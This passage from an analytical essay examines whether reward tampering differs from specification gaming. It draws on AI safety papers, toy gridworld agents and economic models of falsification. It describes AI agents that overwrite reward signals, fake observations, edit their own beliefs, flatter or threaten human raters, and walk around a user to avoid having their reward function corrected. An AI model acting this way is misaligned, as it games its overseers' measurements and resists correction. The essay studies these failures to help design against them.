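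A reader replied that the same goes for Goodhart's law in general. A boat that circles to hit the same blocks is only misbehaving if somebody wanted it to finish the race, so if dependence on a goal made tampering unreal, it would make gaming unreal too. The grid raises a further difficulty, though. To call something gaming, a person needs to know what the designers wanted, and to call it tampering, the person also needs to know which part of the world the designers meant as the measurement. The graph U* → U ← W, as *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* uses it, doesn't settle which part that is, because the modeller decides what W stands for. According to *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, an agent can't learn the answer from its own experience either, because no observation can refute the idea that its designers were pleased by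 the sending of the reward itself.

### Six places to interfere

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) adds embeddedness one piece at a time to make it easier to handle. It starts with AIXI, whose actions affect only the state of the world, and then lets the agent's actions affect one internal part after another, which gives six points of attack.

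| What the agent changes | How | When it has a reason to |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Overwrites the number | Whenever it can reach the signal |
| Reward function | Makes every input earn the maximum | Whenever it can reach the function |
| Observation | Replaces what it sees with the best-paid sight | If reward depends on observations |
| Observation mapping | Makes every state look like the best-paid sight | If reward depends on observations |
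| Belief | Edits what it has stored about the world | If reward depends on beliefs |
| Belief updating | Treats all evidence as good news | If reward depends on beliefs |

The last column is the most useful part of the scheme. An agent can gain by faking its observations if its reward comes from a camera, but not if its reward comes directly from the true state of the world. Basing the reward on the agent's beliefs instead of its observations doesn't solve the problem, because the agent then has a reason to interfere with its own beliefs.

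All six depend on first separating the state from everything else, because Majha and colleagues count an action as wireheading if it acts on anything but the state. They admit that the boundary between state and observation is a "difficult modeling choice", and loosely treat observations as the part of the world that directly affects the sensors. On that reading, the air around the caretaker's thermometer is part of the observation, and warming it is wireheading. If a modeller instead drew the boundary at the glass of the bulb, the air would be part of the state and warming it would be gaming.

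Majha and colleagues tested four of the six attacks, leaving out those on beliefs. Their agents moved around simulated grids between 7 and 20 squares wide. Each grid had a blue tile that carried out one attack for any agent that stepped on it. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went to the tile. This is good evidence that planners take such shortcuts when they find them. The experiment can't show that the six categories exist independently of how someone draws the diagram, because the researchers programmed each tile to carry out an attack from one of those categories.

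Their definition also covers some acts that nobody would mind, such as an agent wiping a dirty lens to improve its observations. Wiping the lens and taping a picture over it both change the observation mapping, and the diagram doesn't show which the designers would welcome.

### Repairs on either side of the line

The survey *AI Finds A Way*, which collects firsthand stories of surprising AI behaviour, calls the boundary between flawed rewards and exploited environments fuzzy because the reward and the environment specify a task together. Sometimes either could be fixed. In an early version of a hide-and-seek experiment, the playing area had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. *AI Finds A Way* lists the case under environments because the fix changed both the environment and the reward,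 but adds that it could easily have gone under rewards.

Another case seems misclassified under the survey's own rule that a flawed reward usually calls for a change in what earns reward. Researchers were training a simulated robot claw to grasp objects, and people judged its attempts from video clips. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The survey classifies this as a flawed reward, but the researchers solved it by adding visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth, and they kept rewarding what looked like a grasp.

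Neither of the survey's categories is the same as tampering. Seekers who exploited a physics bug to "surf" on boxes broke the designers' assumptions, but the program still correctly recorded whom they had found. So the survey's difficulty in sorting its cases is only indirect evidence about the line between world and measurement.

In one of its stories, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained an agent to play inside the imitation. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting, and even put out fireballs as they formed. These tricks would fail in the real game. The imitation was the agent's whole world, and the agent had found a clever way to survive in it. But for researchers who wanted to know how well the agent would play Doom, the imitation was a measuring instrument, and the agent had made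 it give the wrong answer. No one could tell from a complete description of the network whether it was a world or a measuring instrument.

### What a purpose settles

Many facts depend on a purpose without being matters of opinion. A kettle that switches off at 80 °C is faulty if the maker sold it for boiling water, but works correctly if the maker sold it for green tea. The kettle's physical properties don't determine its purpose, but once somebody has chosen one, anyone with a thermometer can check whether the kettle malfunctions. Whether something counts as tampering may depend on a purpose in the same way.

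This fully answers Armstrong's inspector example. The same behaviour succeeds in one version of the story and fails in the other because the two versions have different goals. Two observers who knew what the designers wanted would agree about both versions.

In the grid example, knowing that the designers wanted diamonds is enough to tell that the agent failed them, but not whether it tampered with the reward function or gamed a larger one. To decide that, we also need to know what the parts are for. When a car won't start, a mechanic who blames the fuel pump is relying on what the pump is for. In the same way, if the designers put the two tiles there to record what should count, and meant only the user to change them, then an agent that flips them is tampering. In real systems these purposes are usually clear. A programmer who writes a file of tests for a coding task knows that the file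 is for checking answers.

Purposes also answer the puzzle about the picture in front of the camera. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, but its job is to show whether there are diamonds in the goal area. In a footnote, Everitt and colleagues loosely define the relation that matters by what would happen to the reward function's input if somebody changed a relevant feature of the world. Take the diamonds away, and

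before the picture goes up, P(image shows diamonds | do(no diamonds)) = 0,
after it goes up, P(image shows diamonds | do(no diamonds)) = 1.

Anybody could run that test, including a person who thought the designers' interest in diamonds was silly.

The test isn't enough, though, because the image also stops responding to the diamonds when the robot harmlessly turns its head. Someone still has to decide how much variation is acceptable.

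### The air round the thermometer

Designers can say in advance what is forbidden. The owners of the flats might write into the caretaker's contract that nobody may place a source of heat within two metres of the thermometer, and that its reading must stay within 1 °C of a second thermometer across the room. A stranger could then tell from the contract and the room that the pocket of warm air was out of bounds, without asking the owners what they had meant or settling whether the air belongs to the state or the observation.

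Something close to the caretaker's trick may have happened in Paris. According to DL News, temperature readings at Charles de Gaulle Airport rose sharply and then quickly fell on the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026. A few new accounts on Polymarket, a betting platform, won large sums on the city's weather on those days. Michigan Public (2026) reported that people on online forums suspected someone had used a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer, and that the authorities were still investigating.

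If somebody did use a hairdryer, the sensor may have correctly reported the temperature of the air around it. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, reports that Météo-France, the national weather agency, nevertheless complained to the police of "tampering of an automated data processing system". The agency could call this tampering because it uses the sensor to measure daily temperatures for Paris, not just for the air beside a runway. It could also compare the reading with one from another sensor in the city, which showed no such spike. A gambler whose bet depended on the reading might have wanted only a high number, but the sensor was still there to measure the temperature in Paris.

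Writing the range down works well here because a weather sensor has one purpose and people can list most of the ways to interfere with it. But a range that is too narrow will still miss some. If the caretaker's contract covers only sources of heat, it leaves out a blanket that keeps the thermometer warm while the room cools, although the second thermometer would probably reveal it.

### Raters who are flattered or deceived

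An intended range is much harder to write down for a person. When people score an AI system's work, they are part of the measurement channel, which runs from the work to what they see of it, then to their judgement, and then to the reward.

Deception is easier to classify. The robot claw's judges meant to reward grasping, but the claw wasn't grasping, and they would have changed their verdict if they had seen it from the side. Once the purpose is specified, the error is as clear as in the example of the picture and the camera. Threats are also easy to classify. *Defining AI wireheading* counts an AI that threatens the people who decide its reward as a clear case of wireheading, and it is hard to think of a designer who would disagree.

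Flattery is harder to classify. Suppose a rater gives an accurate answer four points out of five, but gives the same answer five if it opens with a compliment. The extra point is an error in the channel if the designers want accuracy, but if they want users to go away happy, the compliment is part of what the system is meant to provide. Specifying the purpose would settle which case applies, but many designers want both and have never said how much weight each should get.

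A written range doesn't help much, because almost any contact with an AI system can change how a person judges it. Suppose an assistant explains some statistics to a rater, who then starts marking sloppy answers down. The assistant has changed how answers relate to scores, just as taping a picture to a camera's lens changes how the scene relates to the image, but most designers would welcome the change. A rule against any influence on raters would forbid teaching them, while a rule against only lies and threats would allow flattery. Demski and Garrabrant describe a related problem with an AI that tries to help a toddler and could make the toddler seem to want almost anything by choosing how to set up its questions. There may be no neutral way of asking to use as a reference point, as a second thermometer can be used for a room's temperature.

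The drug that makes people want only the drug is worse still, because it changes the purpose. If the goal is to give people what they want, then by giving them the drug the agent has failed by their old wishes but succeeded by their new ones. Designers can choose to go by the old wishes, but a rule that ignored every later change would also ignore the changes people make for good reasons.

Everitt and colleagues give a possible present-day example, the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to collect more "likes". They say this would be tampering if the hypothesis is true and the algorithms' task is to show people useful content. The second condition is needed because a company that wanted only likes would have no reason to call this tampering.

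### An agent that rewrites its own beliefs

Beliefs seem even more private than ratings, but they are easier to deal with in one respect, because a belief can be false whatever the designers want. Majha and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that gets more reward the tidier it believes a room to be. Closing its eyes wouldn't increase its reward, because that gives it no reason to believe the mess has gone. But it might find the memory address that stores the belief and write in "perfectly tidy". Someone could then discover that the belief was false by looking at the room. If a robot is 90% confident that each of a hundred rooms is tidy, it should be right about roughly ninety of them, but a robot that edits its memory could be wrong about them all.

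The check requires somebody to read the belief correctly, and that depends on a convention. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one predictive model stores 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and another stores it as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose the first possibility is that the room is tidy, and the reward is the first number in the pair. If the agent switches from the first model to the second, its reward drops from 0.9 to 0.1, although neither the room nor its confidence has changed. An agent that started with the second model could gain just as much by switching to the first. It would believe nothing false, so comparing its beliefs with the room wouldn't reveal the switch.

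Designers could forbid the agent to change its predictive model, but training also changes the model, and they usually want the agent to keep learning. They would need a rule that allows learning but forbids convenient changes to how the model encodes its beliefs. Such a rule may be possible if they can translate the old model's beliefs into the new model's. If the model is a large neural network whose internal states nobody can fully interpret, they may not know what those states meant even before the change.

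*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that some reward functions defined on the state of the agent's world model directly reward self-delusion. An agent that deludes itself under such a function corrupts its beliefs, but it also does what the function rewards. It seems reasonable to call this both tampering and gaming, and insisting on only one label wouldn't help anyone fix the problem.

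### Vague borders and clear cases

Some cases will stay unclear even after the designers have explained themselves, but the distinction can still be useful, just as we can tell day from night without an exact boundary between them. *Defining AI wireheading* relies on this. Under its definition, an agent wireheads if it manipulates a *narrow* measurement channel, one much smaller than whatever the channel is supposed to measure, and so stops it from measuring the goal. Any part of the set-up can count as the channel if it can usefully be described as one, so the definition doesn't specify the channel in advance.

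"Much smaller" is a matter of judgement. A caretaker who warms five litres of air in a room of 100,000 litres has clearly worked on a narrow channel, and one who warms all of it has done the job. One who hangs a curtain across the middle and heats only the thermometer's half is somewhere in between. Similarly, the small domes that Armstrong's AI builds round barometers could grow and merge until one covered the planet, at which point the AI would no longer be wireheading.

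Whether an agent is wireheading also depends on its environment. Armstrong doubts that the circling boat is wireheading, because steering and hitting targets make up most of its small world. He would find the label more natural if an agent raised its score by circling in a corner of SimCity, a game about building and running a city, because that score is supposed to reflect far more.

One reader objected that a system maximising something simple would build either small domes or a planetary one, because no reasonably simple objective would favour a medium-sized dome. If that is right, agents may rarely choose the intermediate acts that are hard to classify. The argument is plausible for barometers scattered thinly over a planet. It is weaker where the instruments stand close together, since the easiest dome to build might then cover a whole neighbourhood. It is weaker still for human raters,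 because a system trained on their approval could easily settle on a moderate amount of flattery.

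## Is the difference one of degree or of kind?

If agents tend to skip the intermediate acts, their behaviour could change abruptly as they become more capable. An abrupt change wouldn't be good evidence for or against the argument that tampering is only an extreme case of causal Goodhart. Some simple arithmetic shows that an extreme case need not arrive gradually.

### Ten hours and two ways to spend them

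Suppose an agent has T hours and follows whichever plan gives the highest reported total. An hour of honest work produces one real unit and adds one to the record. Tampering takes four hours to set up, and after that each hour adds three units to the record and produces nothing real. So

honest work: M = T and G = T,
tampering: M = 3(T − 4) and G = 0.

Splitting the time between honest work and false entries never produces a higher record than spending it all on whichever adds more, because once the set-up is finished, an hour of false entries adds as much to the record as three hours of honest work.

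| Hours | M from work | M from tampering | What the agent does | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3 | Works | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | Either | 6 or 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 9 | Tampers | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 18 | Tampers | 0 |

At six hours, real output falls from six units to none, but somebody who saw only the record would notice no drop. The recorded total keeps rising, by three units for each extra hour instead of one. Just past the threshold, at 6.1 hours, tampering adds 0.2 units to the record and removes 6.1 units of real output.

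If the set-up takes k hours and tampering then yields r units an hour, where r is more than 1, the agent's threshold for switching to tampering is rk/(r − 1) hours. Better locks that doubled the set-up time to eight hours would raise the threshold from six hours to twelve, and so would a limit of 1.5 false units an hour, but neither would remove it.

Every number in the table would be the same for a nail factory whose planners set its target by weight. The usual machines produce one unit of useful nails an hour. Retooling takes four hours, after which the factory makes three units an hour of nails too big to use. If it has ten hours and retools, the scales show 18 units and the builders get no nails they can use. But nobody has tampered with the scales, and all 18 units of iron are in the yard.

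A sudden collapse therefore isn't unique to tampering. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) similarly concludes that when an ordinary proxy leaves out something the designer cares about, optimising it can sacrifice an arbitrarily large amount of that thing for an arbitrarily small gain in the score, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.

Tampering also doesn't have to cause a collapse. Suppose it needs no set-up, but large false totals attract auditors, so the first hour of forging adds three units, the second adds two, and each later hour adds half a unit. The agent will forge for two hours and work for the rest. With five hours, M is 8 and G is 3. With ten hours, M is 13 and G is 8. A more capable agent delivers more real output in this case, even though it falsifies the record every time.

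Wang and Huang's *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* contains a model similar to the hours model but more general. They conjecture that an agent puts all its resources into production until its capability passes a threshold, and then spends some of them on making its work harder to evaluate. Production has diminishing returns, so at some point degrading the evaluation becomes the better use of an extra hour. The agent's objective stays the same throughout. Just above the threshold there may be a "capability trap", in which a more capable agent leaves its principal worse off. Wang and Huang say their proof is only partial.

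They call behaviour on either side of the threshold qualitatively different. The existence of a threshold can't justify this, because the nail factory has one too. Their better reason is that improving the evaluation helps below the threshold but may be self-defeating above it, if the agent can degrade the evaluation faster than the principal can improve it.

### Measuring again

Measuring again reveals a difference between the forger and the factory. The *re-measurement test* proposed here, which none of the works above uses in this form, leaves the world as the agent left it and measures the same thing through a new channel that nobody has touched. If the new reading matches the old one, the original channel was sound, even if something else went wrong.

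A fresh scale under the heavy nails will show 18. A fresh count of the forger's output will show 0. If m₀ stands for the fresh reading, the total error splits into two parts:

M − G = (M − m₀) + (m₀ − G).

The gap between M and m₀ is the error from the channel, and the gap between m₀ and G is the error that would remain even with a sound channel. The forger's error of 18 is all in the first gap, and the factory's error of 18 is all in the second. A factory that made heavy nails and also added two units to its books would have an error of 20, with 2 in the first gap and 18 in the second.

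The answer is mixed. Each error can be large or small, and one agent can cause both, but increasing one never turns it into the other. A restaurant bill can be too high because the prices are too high or because the waiter added them up wrong, and raising the prices further doesn't turn the first problem into the second.

Chicago's schools ran something close to this test when they retested suspicious classrooms, and so did Chinese cities when they replaced hand-reported pollution figures with automated ones. REALab could do so at every step of its simulation.

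The caretaker's thermometer is harder. Suppose the room started at 14 °C and somebody checks the log with a new thermometer.

| What the caretaker does | Log | New thermometer on the same hook | New thermometer across the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns up the boiler | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Warms only the air round the hook | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| Holds a lighter to the bulb | 20 | 14, or higher if the lighter stays lit | 14 |
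| Rewrites the log | 20 | 14 | 14 |

Wherever the new thermometer hangs, the boiler passes and the rewritten log fails. The warmed air passes if the new thermometer hangs on the same hook and fails if it hangs across the room. For the lighter, the result also depends on whether the flame counts as part of the world that has to stay as it was. The result for the picture in front of the camera depends on placement too, because a new camera on the same bracket will photograph the picture, while one a metre to the side will photograph an empty goal area.

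One repair is to allow the new instrument anywhere the designers would have been equally happy to put the old one, but it is hard to know where to stop. The owners of the flats presumably didn't mind which wall the thermometer hung on, so the warmed air and the lighter now fail, as does the picture. But Soviet planners might have been equally happy to count nails instead of weighing them, and a count would have exposed the heavy nails too. The new instrument therefore has to measure the same quantity as the old one, and sometimes nobody has specified that quantity.

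Exams are hard to classify. Pupils who have memorised the answers to forty questions will do just as well if they sit the same forty again, but worse on forty new ones. If the quantity being measured is the score on those particular questions, their teacher has gamed the exam; if it is reading ability, the teacher has damaged the measuring instrument. *Defining AI wireheading* says that teaching to the test usually isn't wireheading, because teachers would drill pupils and have them memorise facts anyway. Some economists, however, classify it with forgery.

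The test also gives some plainly wrong answers. The caretaker who locks out the engineer leaves a thermometer that reads two degrees too high, but he passes the test because an untouched copy with the same fault would agree with it. The rater who learned some statistics from an AI assistant fails because she will mark differently from a new rater, even though the lesson was welcome. The test detects a change in the channel, but somebody still has to decide whether the change was welcome.

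The test works better for flattery and bribery. A new rater would probably also give the extra point for a compliment in the answer, so flattery counts as gaming. Bribery counts as tampering because a new rater who hasn't received the bribe would not give the extra point.

### What economists do with falsified inputs

Economists have modelled falsification for decades, mostly without asking whether it is a separate kind of Goodhart failure. Their models are still relevant to that question, because each must either represent falsification separately from real activity or use the same equation for both.

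In *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989), two people share a risk. One has a certain income and doesn't mind risk. The other dislikes risk and has an income that depends on luck, such as a farmer's harvest. The harvest is public, but the farmer can falsify it at a cost, for instance by hiding grain. Nobody chooses how hard to work, so falsification is the only thing the contract has to guard against.

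The best contract that gives the farmer no reason to falsify has terms that stay fixed for poor harvests and vary less than one for one with good harvests. The terms can't vary too much because the farmer would then gain by underreporting. For example, if hiding a sack costs the farmer a third of its value, a contract that takes half of every extra sack makes hiding worthwhile. The contract can take at most a third, which leaves the farmer with less insurance. Lacker and Weinberg also found that the best contract overall may involve some falsification. In this model, falsification differs from effort because it changes the report but not the harvest, but a cost function describes everything that matters about it.

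Another way to deal with false claims is to verify them, which means paying for a second measurement. *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud*, a survey by Picard, distinguishes models in which the insurer pays to verify a claim from models in which the policyholder spends resources to make a false claim hard to detect.

The clearest case for treating tampering as a separate problem comes from *Moral Hazard with Counterfeit Signals* (Clausen, 2011), which models an agent who chooses both how hard to work and whether to cheat. The agent's effort produces signals, and the agent can replace some of them with counterfeits. If perfect counterfeits cost nothing, the agent would fake the work under any contract, so the employer offers none and the market fails without any fraud taking place.

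Clausen's introductory example has three signals. The signal is always A without effort, and is equally likely to be A, B or C with effort. The agent can replace an A with a counterfeit B at no cost, but can't fake a C. Genuine Bs and Cs are equally good evidence of effort, yet the best contract that avoids fraud pays no more for a B than for an A, and pays extra only for a C. An employer therefore has to know both how well a signal tracks effort and how easily the agent could forge it. These correspond to a metric's accuracy and its security, and the distinction changes what the employer should pay.

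Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, use one equation for everything. Each agent has a natural level η, such as a website's real relevance, and a gaming ability γ. The designer, such as a search engine, sees only

x = η + mβγ,

where β is how strongly the website's ranking responds to x, and m is how easy x is to manipulate or how much is at stake. The designer wants the ranking to match η as closely as possible.

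Suppose m is 1, and η and γ are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. A naive designer who studied websites before anyone manipulated them would set β to 1. Even after adjusting for the average level of manipulation, the mean squared error would be 1, no better than ignoring the data. A designer who kept re-estimating the relationship and updating the rule would settle on a β of about 0.68, with an error of about 0.32. The best β is about 0.59, with an error of about 0.29. The weight that best fits the data at that point is about 0.74, so the designer has to commit to a lower weight than the fit supports. The lower weight discourages manipulation, which makes the data more informative.

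Frankel and Kartik apply this to search-engine optimisation, paid-for reviews and studying for a particular test. A fake review is a false record, whereas studying is a real activity, but the model distinguishes them only by its parameters, treating falsification as an action with a different cost. The distinction matters when they relax their assumption that manipulation produces nothing of value. They note that their advice could reverse if the designer wanted to encourage higher values of x. A school might well want its pupils to study harder, even for a test, but it is hard to imagine an online shop wanting more fake reviews.

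In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) study a regulator who wants to approve only products that meet a standard, and a manufacturer who wants approval regardless. The manufacturer can secretly falsify what goes into the test, and bigger falsifications cost more. The best test sets the pass mark above the real standard and relies on the manufacturer to falsify the input for some good products so that they pass.

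Suppose a car deserves approval if its true score is at least 0, approval is worth 1 to the manufacturer, and each point of falsification costs 0.5. If the pass mark is 0, the maker of a car that scores −1 can falsify a pass for 0.5. If the pass mark is 2, the same pass would cost 1.5, which is more than approval is worth. Falsifying a pass for a car that scores 1 would cost only 0.5, so its maker does it. With this pass mark, the regulator approves all the good cars and none of the bad ones. When falsification is cheaper, even the best test must pass some bad cars, and when it is free, the test conveys no information unless the regulator can detect falsification.

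Perez-Richet and Skreta use the same model for carmakers that fit defeat devices, banks that hide assets during stress tests, shoppers who change their browsing to get better prices, and teachers who teach to the test. In an earlier version, Skreta and Perez-Richet (2021) state explicitly that all of these falsify the state of the world that the test is meant to reveal. The cost of falsification in the model can represent a fine, equipment, a guilty conscience or the inconvenience of behaving unnaturally. This is the strongest economic support for treating tampering as a difference of degree, since forging a result and cramming for a test differ in the model only in their cost.

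However, the model assumes that the cost always rises with the size of the falsification, which isn't true of some tampering. Heating a thermometer to 25 °C takes more fuel than heating it to 20 °C, but writing "25" in the log takes no more effort than writing "20", so a stricter pass mark wouldn't deter a caretaker from falsifying the log. Real activities, even useless ones, usually cost more as the number rises. Heavier nails, for example, need more iron. Altering a record often costs the same whatever the number, particularly on a computer. So even an economist who cares only about costs has a reason to ask whether the agent is changing the world or the record, because the answer affects how the cost varies with the number as well as how large it is.

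### What each side can grant

Campbell's followers can accept that a false figure and a true but uninformative one are different errors, since measuring again would expose only the false figure. They can still argue that pressure causes both. In Frankel and Kartik's model, higher stakes increase manipulation, whatever form it takes.

People who classify tampering as causal Goodhart can accept the split between the two errors and keep their diagram, because the forger and the factory both raise the metric without going through the goal. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* already proposes taking the proxy less literally in cases of gaming and changing the causal structure in cases of tampering. But people who classify tampering this way should give up the idea that it is gaming taken further, because the scales stay accurate however heavy the factory makes its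 nails.

Those who think tampering is a separate kind of failure have to stop citing sudden collapse as a sign of it. They should also accept that tampering can be slight, that it can occur alongside gaming, and that a regulator may need only a single cost function when bigger lies cost more.

Those who think the line depends on the observer can agree that re-measuring gives a definite answer once somebody has specified the quantity, the instrument and its placement. But they can fairly reply that somebody had to make those choices, and that for exams and human raters nobody may have done so.

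## Do agent designs that remove the motive to tamper show that it is distinct?

A second measurement can reveal tampering only after it has happened. AI researchers have also tried to design agents that have no reason to tamper, and these designs offer another way to test whether tampering is distinct from gaming. If a design removes the reason to tamper but leaves gaming as it was, the two failures presumably have different causes. Similarly, doctors can infer that malaria and typhoid have different causes because quinine cures malaria but not typhoid.

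In the perfect-reward thought experiment, a perfect reward function would end gaming, but an agent could still replace the function. This meets half of the test. The other half requires a remedy that works against tampering but not gaming.

### Reading incentives from a diagram

Everitt and colleagues collected the main designs and analysed each with a *causal influence diagram*, a causal graph that includes a decision-maker. Squares mark decisions, diamonds mark things the agent tries to maximise, and circles mark everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

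An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a diamond. For the caretaker, two chains lead to the bonus:

caretaker's action → room temperature → log → bonus
caretaker's action → log → bonus

He may gain by falsifying the log because of the second chain. Suppose the owners also keep a log in the cellar that doesn't affect his bonus. He could falsify that one too, but he would gain nothing, because no chain runs through it to the bonus. An agent has no incentive to falsify a log without such a chain, however clever the agent is, though having a chain doesn't guarantee an incentive.

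If something affects the reward only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. If the caretaker reads a weather forecast before he orders coal, he would like the forecast to be more accurate, but he gains nothing by falsifying it.

### Rocks, diamonds and a user in the way

In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the two tiles that set the reward start with the wrong values, so the program pays for rocks and charges for diamonds. The user who can correct them stands directly below the agent's starting square. With one diamond and two rocks on the grid, the possible scores are:

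| What ends up in the goal area | Starting values (diamond −1, rock +1) | Both values at +1 | Intended values (diamond +1, rock −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| The diamond and two rocks | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| The diamond alone | −1 | 1 | 1 |

A standard agent can choose the column as well as the row, so it flips the diamond tile and goes for the 3.

Everitt and colleagues trace one remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who met the problem in 2007 while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. At each moment k, the agent judges its possible futures with the reward function it has at that moment:

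standard agent: maximise the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future times t,
current-reward-function agent: maximise the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k).

Stepping on a tile changes later reward functions but not the one used to evaluate the agent's behavior. Under the starting values, collecting everything is worth 1 and collecting only the rocks is worth 2, so the agent has no reason to step on it.

How the agent treats the user depends on whether it plans for changes to its reward function. A version that does plan for them foresees that after a correction it would bring in the diamond and leave out the rocks, an outcome its present function scores at −1. It therefore walks round the user and collects rocks. Everitt and colleagues count avoiding the user as tampering, so this design removes the motive to rewrite the function but creates a motive to protect it. The agent scores −2 by the designers' values,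 worse than the −1 of the agent that flipped the tile.

The other version plans as if its current reward function would not change, so it has no reason to seek or avoid a correction. It passes the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds as intended, partly because the user stands on its route. If the user had stood in a far corner, the agent would have had no reason to go there and would presumably have kept collecting rocks. Its behaviour can also look contradictory, because it may carry rocks into the goal area and then carry them out again after a correction.

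A *direct learning* agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and uses the user's actions as evidence about it. It can't tamper with the fact, and the evidence affects its reward only through its own later decisions. So if it knows that the user is trustworthy, it visits the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. If the grid also contained an untrustworthy source of information, the agent would ignore it.

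A *counterfactual* agent maximizes the reward function it would have received if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. Once it has learned how the user behaves, it can predict that the user would have set the tiles to reward diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Influencing the user now cannot change what the user would have done under that policy.

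Everitt and colleagues use a second grid for input tampering. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. Each step on a certain tile covers one of the four squares in its view with a fake diamond, but a fifth step removes all the fakes. A standard agent covers all four squares with fakes and walks to the goal area.

Bill Hibbard's 2012 remedy is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on the image. The agent trains a model to predict what it will see next, including what it will see if the fakes come off. Keeping track of the real diamonds helps the model make these predictions, so a suitable reward function can use the agent's beliefs about where they are, and the agent gets no reward for the fakes.

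### What the designs take for granted

| Design | What it needs | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Current reward function, planning for changes | The function affects the world only through the agent's actions, carries no information about how the world works, and scores only states of the world | The agent may rewrite its function to convince others that it will cooperate, or to learn something from the user's reaction |
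| Current reward function, ignoring changes | The function affects the world only through the agent's actions and scores only states of the world | The agent may still rewrite its function to convince others |
| Direct learning | The designers have correctly described how the user's behaviour reflects what the user wants | The agent may dismiss a good correction, or learn from evidence that it has corrupted |
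| Counterfactual | The agent can learn how the user responds, and the user would respond in the same way in the imagined case | The agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the imagined case |
| Belief-based reward | The reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs, and the agent's observations sometimes reveal progress on the task | The agent may seek out beliefs that the function misreads |

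Even when all of this holds, a learning agent might forcefully interrogate the user to get better evidence about what the user wants. Direct learning also depends heavily on the designers' description of the user, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't check the description against it.

Belief-based reward can replace input tampering with a specification problem. If the reward function misreads the agent's beliefs, the agent can earn a high reward without corrupting its camera or its model of the world, which Everitt and colleagues call gaming. The remedy therefore works only as far as someone has specified a reward function that reads those beliefs correctly.

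Everitt and colleagues concede that their designs "leave open the problem of specifying a good reward function in the first place". This supports treating tampering as a separate category, because a remedy that fixed both failures would not distinguish them. For example, if the reward function permanently rewarded rocks, either version of the current-reward-function agent would leave the tiles alone but still fill the goal area with rocks.

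Direct learning fits less well, because the same method avoided tampering and overcame a mistake in the reward. The program started with the wrong values, but the direct learner still ended up gathering diamonds. The concession still applies, but the mistake direct learning can't overcome is in the designers' description of the user.

### One corruption function for both failures

Two years before the rocks and diamonds, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put gaming and tampering into a single model. Each state s has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C_s turns it into the reward the agent observes:

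observed reward = C_s(true reward).

The same symbol covers all three of their examples: the boat that circles to hit the same targets, a house robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, and an agent that hijacks its reward channel. The boat is a case of gaming, while in the other two something goes wrong in the reward channel.

In this general form the problem has no good solution. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 when it bakes cakes. Both readings may be true, or the corruption may have swapped them, and the robot can't tell which. Over ten steps, a robot that always showers earns 10 if the readings are true and 0 if they were swapped. A robot that divides its time equally earns 5 in both cases. Whatever the robot does, it falls at least 5 short of the best possible total in one of the two cases. The general theorem is that if the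 corruption can take any form, every agent's worst shortfall is at least half that of the worst agent.

Limiting the number of corrupt states doesn't solve the problem. Even an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence of true reward can settle permanently in a bad state if nothing tells it which states are corrupt. With ten states that might be corrupt, its average shortfall can reach 0.9 per step, when the most it could earn is 1.

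One remedy is *decoupled feedback*, which lets an agent learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. For example, a supervisor might evaluate the shower while the robot is in the kitchen. If at most q states produce false reports, a majority vote among reports from more than 2q states gives the correct reward, so three reports are enough when one state produces false reports.

This remedy works for the shower but probably not for the boat. The shower breaks the sensor only while the robot is standing in it, so reports from elsewhere are accurate. The boat's scoring program would overvalue the circling wherever the boat was when somebody consulted the program. Everitt and colleagues say that their 2017 assumption is natural for errors in the senses, and that a supervisor's misjudgements probably need different assumptions. The model uses one symbol for both failures, but decoupled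 feedback separates them because it corrects only errors that depend on where the agent receives a report, not errors that every report repeats.

Their other remedy, *quantilisation*, makes no such separation. The agent chooses at random among options that look good enough, instead of taking the one that looks best. If 100 states look good enough and 5 of them are corrupt, an agent that is equally likely to choose any of them will choose a corrupt one 5% of the time, whether the cause is a broken sensor or a badly chosen score. A later remedy also relies on the pattern of the errors. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) showed that an agent can identify corrupt states and learn the best policy if the corruption is "spiky" enough, and its algorithm did so in two simple grids.

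### Asking about one action while taking another

A more practical form of decoupling came from the DeepMind group that built REALab, the simulation that stores feedback as the distance between two movable blocks. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agent learns from *approval*, a score for how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. The agent therefore only has to learn to take the action with the highest approval at each step.

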